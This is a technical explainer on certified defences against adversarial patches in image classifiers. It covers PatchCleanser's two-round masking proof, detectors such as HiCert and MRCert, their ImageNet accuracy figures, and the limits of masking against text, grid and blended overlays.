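For a picture of 6 by 6 pixels, a patch of 2 by 2 and s = 2, the masks are 3 pixels wide. They cover columns 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6, the last starting a pixel early to stay inside the picture. Using the same three ranges for the rows gives nine masks. The patch has 25 possible positions, and in each of them at least one mask hides it completely.

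For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of 32 by 32, Xiang and colleagues use 36 masks in six rows of six. By the formula, each mask is 64 by 64 pixels and hides 8% of the picture. Fewer masks would save time, but they would have to be larger. With four, each would hide a third of the picture.

### Two rounds of masks

Suppose the tiny picture shows a dog, and an attacker has put a "toaster" patch in the top right corner. The model might give these answers under the nine masks:

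| | Mask over columns 1–3 | Mask over columns 3–5 | Mask over columns 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–3 | toaster | teapot | dog |
| Rows 3–5 | toaster | toaster | toaster |
| Rows 4–6 | toaster | toaster | toaster |

Only the top right mask hides the whole patch. The mask to its left hides half of the patch, which changes the answer to "teapot" in this invented example.

If all nine answers agreed, the program would return that answer. Here they disagree, so it takes each of the two masks that gave a minority answer and adds each of the nine masks to it in turn. The top right mask covers the patch, so the model's input is a dog with one or two blank areas. If the model's answer is "dog" all nine times, the program returns "dog".

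With the "teapot" mask in place, part of the patch is still visible. But one of the nine added masks, the top right one, hides the patch and changes the answer to "dog". Because the nine answers are not unanimous, the program discards "teapot". If it discarded every minority answer, it would return the majority answer from the first round.

### Why the answer is guaranteed

The guarantee applies to a picture if the model classifies the clean version correctly under every pair of masks:

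$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

Here f is the model, x the clean picture and y the right label, and ⊙ blanks out the pixels under a mask. The two masks may be the same. The proof relies on the fact that a clean picture and its patched version look identical once a mask hides the patch, so the model must give both the same answer. This rules out every way of returning a wrong label:

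1. The first round cannot be unanimously wrong, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the right answer.
2. A wrong minority answer cannot survive the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and brings back the right answer.
3. A wrong majority answer cannot win by default. The right answer is then in the minority, and the mask that hides the patch gives it unanimously in the second round, so the program returns it.

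Checking the condition with 36 masks takes 666 model runs per picture, 36 with one mask and 630 with two different masks. In ordinary use, the program needs only 36 runs when all the answers agree. When they disagree, it needs another 36 runs for each mask it examines in the second round.

The proof makes no assumption about what is in the patch, so a better-designed attack cannot break it. But the check requires the clean picture and its correct label, so a tester can run it on a test set but not on a newly uploaded picture.

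### Accuracy on ImageNet

These are the results of Xiang and colleagues for a vision transformer with 36 masks:

| Assumed patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.8% | none |
| 1% of the picture | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% (64 by 64 pixels) | over 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% (112 by 112 pixels) | over 80% | 20.5% |

The best earlier defence in their comparison had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0% for a 2% patch.

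Certified accuracy is a lower limit, and accuracy under any particular attack is usually higher. The 82.7% that an undefended ViT-B/16 scored with ready-made patches is not comparable with certified accuracy, which also covers patches optimised against the defended model and its masks.

PatchCleanser loses about one point of clean accuracy, which is small for a defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean pictures than ordinary models of the same design. These models were trained to withstand small changes to every pixel, and the comparison includes no patch defences, so it does not show which kind of defence is better.

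PatchCleanser's main drawback is computing time. It took 0.67 seconds per picture on the team's hardware. Using fewer masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but lowered certified accuracy for a 2% patch from about 62% to 44.3%.

### Models that cope with masks

The certified accuracy also depends on how well the model classifies pictures with two areas blanked out. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser with an ordinary ResNet-50 certified only 4.8% of 2,000 test pictures of traffic signs against a 2.4% patch. Training the model to handle the masks raised this to 60.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points.

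The same experiment shows that a defence can reduce accuracy if the model is not suited to it. Under a real adversarial patch, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.6% of the pictures correctly without PatchCleanser and 74.6% with it. The model trained for masks reached 85.7% with PatchCleanser.

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to do without the second round by arranging the masks so that exactly k of them cover each possible patch. If the answers under different masks disagree, their program returns the class that appears exactly k times, or the majority answer if there is no such class. They report certified accuracies up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. However, an attacker who controls the answers under all the masks that leave the patch visible might make a wrong class appear exactly k times too, and the rule as described does not specify which of the two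 classes to return.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified patch defences to classifiers that can give one picture several labels. This would suit pictures that really show two objects.

### Warnings instead of answers

A defence can also just warn that a picture may carry a patch. This needs only one round of masks, and the program warns if any masked picture gets a different label from the unmasked one. If a patch has made the unmasked label wrong, the mask that hides the patch restores the right label, which triggers the warning. This is guaranteed for every picture that the model classifies correctly under each single mask.

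This condition is easier to meet than PatchCleanser's because it involves no pairs of masks. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, a detector of this kind reached a certified accuracy of 74.3% for a 2% patch, but only by giving up some clean accuracy. When both defences had a clean accuracy of about 84%, both had a certified accuracy of about 60%. An attacker can also trigger warnings on purpose, which is a problem if nobody is available to look at the flagged pictures.

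A wrong answer under even one mask prevents certification. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50 km/h sign that the paper's model reads as 100 km/h under some masks. If an attacker places a "100" patch under one of those masks, every answer may become "100", with no warning.

Their detector, HiCert, closes this gap by using the model's confidence. It warns if any masked picture gets a different label from the unmasked one, or if the confidence for any masked picture is below a threshold τ. It can certify a clean picture if all the wrong answers under masks have a confidence below that threshold:

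$$\max\{\,c(x \odot m) : f(x \odot m) \ne y\,\} < \tau$$

Here c is the confidence in the model's answer. The proof again uses the mask that hides the patch, since the attacker cannot influence the answer under it. HiCert warns if that answer is right, because it differs from the wrong label on the unmasked picture, and also if it is wrong, because its confidence is then below τ.

For a 2% patch on ImageNet, the earlier detector ViP had a certified accuracy 9.1 points below its clean accuracy. HiCert reduced this gap to 0.1 points. However, raising τ also produces more warnings about harmless pictures, so the small gap alone does not make HiCert a useful detector. With τ = 1, it would warn about every picture and so could certify all of them. A tester should therefore report the share of clean pictures that trigger a warning along with the certified accuracy.

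The team also attacked pictures that the simpler rule without a threshold could not certify. On ImageNet, almost all of these attacks produced a wrong label without a warning. An attacker with access to the model can therefore usually exploit a picture that this kind of detector cannot certify.

### Certifying a picture that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser and HiCert establish their guarantees on clean test pictures. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, want to certify the picture a user submits, which may already carry a patch. They reason that pasting the original pixels over the patch would restore the clean picture, and that this is itself a patch of the same size. So if no patch of the assumed size could change the classifier's answer for the submitted picture, that answer must be the same as for the clean one.

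PatchCleanser's check cannot certify a picture whose label the patch has changed. It would require every masked picture to get the same label as the unmasked one, but the mask that hides the patch brings back the original label. MRCert therefore uses up to four masks at a time:

1. If no pair of masks changes the label, MRCert treats the picture as free of a harmful patch. It issues a certificate if no set of three masks changes the label either.
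2. Otherwise it looks for a mask that hides the patch, which means that adding any two further masks leaves the answer unchanged. It returns that answer, and certifies it if there is such a mask for which adding any three leaves the answer unchanged.
3. If there is no such mask, it assumes that there are two patches, and returns its best guess without a certificate.

The table compares MRCert with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and with VOT, which relies on smoothing, all on ImageNet. The last column gives the share of pictures for which both the clean version and every possible patched version would get a certificate.

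| Defence | Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even when patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 16 by 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 by 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 by 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| VOT | 32 by 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 by 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 by 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

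The team also attacked 500 pictures with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and the undefended model got none of them right. PatchCURE recovered the right label for 62.2% but could certify none. MRCert recovered 49.0% and certified about half of those, or 24.8% of all the pictures. PatchCURE is therefore the better choice for getting as many right answers as possible, and MRCert for someone who needs to know which answers to rely on.

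An MRCert certificate means that a patch has not changed the model's answer, so MRCert can certify a wrong label if the model was already wrong about the clean picture. Certifying the 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

### Detecting patches from learned features

A detector can also learn what patches look like. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal took clean pictures and pictures with the ten ImageNet-Patch patches, and passed both through a trained network. They gave the resulting lists of numbers to simple classifiers, which learned to tell the clean pictures from the patched ones.

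When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best combination used VGG16 and was right on 99.0% of ImageNet pictures. Kumar and Agarwal then trained each detector on one patch and tested it on the other nine. The best combination in this test used a vision transformer and was right 76.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding noise to the test pictures lowered this to about 71%.

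The result ranged from 73% to 84% without noise, depending on the training patch. Training on a single patch severely limits the detector, and a detector trained on nine might recognise the tenth more often. But all ten patches came from the same optimisation program, so a patch made in another way could be harder to detect. The patches were also fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would optimise a new one to fool both the classifier and the detector.

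An accuracy of 77% would also be too low for filtering uploads when few of them contain patches. If the detector is equally accurate on clean and patched pictures, and one upload in 100 contains a patch, only about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

### Overlays that fit under a mask

The masking guarantee covers any change that stays within the assumed region, including an overlay, regardless of how it was made or what it depicts. One emoji at AugLy's default size would cover about 2.3% of a square picture, so the certified accuracy of 59.0% for 3% patches would apply to it.

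A word or a line is too long for a square mask, but masks can have other shapes. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who may use any upright rectangle that covers up to 1% of the picture, from a square to a line one pixel thick. Masks designed for six shapes can cover all of these rectangles. One shape, 12 pixels high and 83 wide, has room for a label with the word "toaster". Another, 5 pixels high and 224 wide, covers a single horizontal line from the grid over the dog.

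On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8% for these rectangles and 68.2% for squares of the same area. The attacker has many more options with rectangles, and the masks include long strips that cross the whole picture.

This guarantee would also hold for a typographic attack with one small label, because a mask that hides the label hides its meaning too. PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so a tester could apply it to CLIP. The tester would have to measure the certified accuracy again, since it depends on how accurately CLIP classifies masked images.

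| Overlay on a 224 by 224 picture | Can one of these masks remove it? |
|---|---|
| One emoji, 34 pixels wide | Yes |
| One text label, up to 12 by 83 pixels | Yes, with rectangular masks |
| One horizontal or vertical line, up to 5 pixels thick | Yes, with rectangular masks |
| One long diagonal line | No; an upright rectangle around it covers most of the picture |
| Grid of lines, repeated text or icons | No |
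| Photograph blended over the whole picture | No |
| Picture shrunk and placed on another photograph | No; the surroundings fill most of the frame |

### Overlays that reach the whole picture

PatchCleanser could not usefully certify pictures against text repeated many times, even if each copy were treated as a small patch. To defend against K patches, it needs combinations of K masks, and it certifies a picture only if the model is right under every combination of 2K masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one square of 2%. With 36 masks and 18 copies of a word, one of the combinations would be all 36 masks at once, which would leave the picture blank. The model gives a blank picture only one label, so the method could certify pictures from at most one class.

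A grid of lines is more regular, so a defender who knew its exact spacing and thickness could use grid-shaped masks. The grid over the dog repeats every 28 pixels in both directions, so it has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions. Two exact masks would leave at least 51% of the picture visible. But the check would take 307,720 model runs per picture and cover only that one kind of grid. The model would also have to recognise the dog behind two blank grids, which is much like recognising it behind the original overlay.

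Masking does not help against a blended photograph, because the overlay is mixed into every pixel and a mask that removed it would remove the whole picture. A guarantee would have to apply up to a maximum opacity instead of a maximum area. Even then, no method could guarantee the right answer for every picture at 50% opacity, because either photograph could be the overlay.

A masking defence can also mislead users if the image has an overlay it was not designed for. If repeated text makes the model answer "menu" under every combination of masks, PatchCleanser returns "menu" and MRCert certifies it. The certificate correctly implies that adding one small patch would not change the answer, but a user might think it means nobody has tampered with the picture. HiCert would warn only if a mask changed the answer or the confidence fell below its threshold. Many overlays probably lower the confidence,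 but HiCert's proof does not cover them.

Researchers have tested training on perturbed pictures as a defence against both patches and overlays. Stimberg and colleagues, for example, trained a vision transformer on overlays and ready-made patches. However, that model has no robustness certificate for any of these pictures, and nobody optimised the patches against it.
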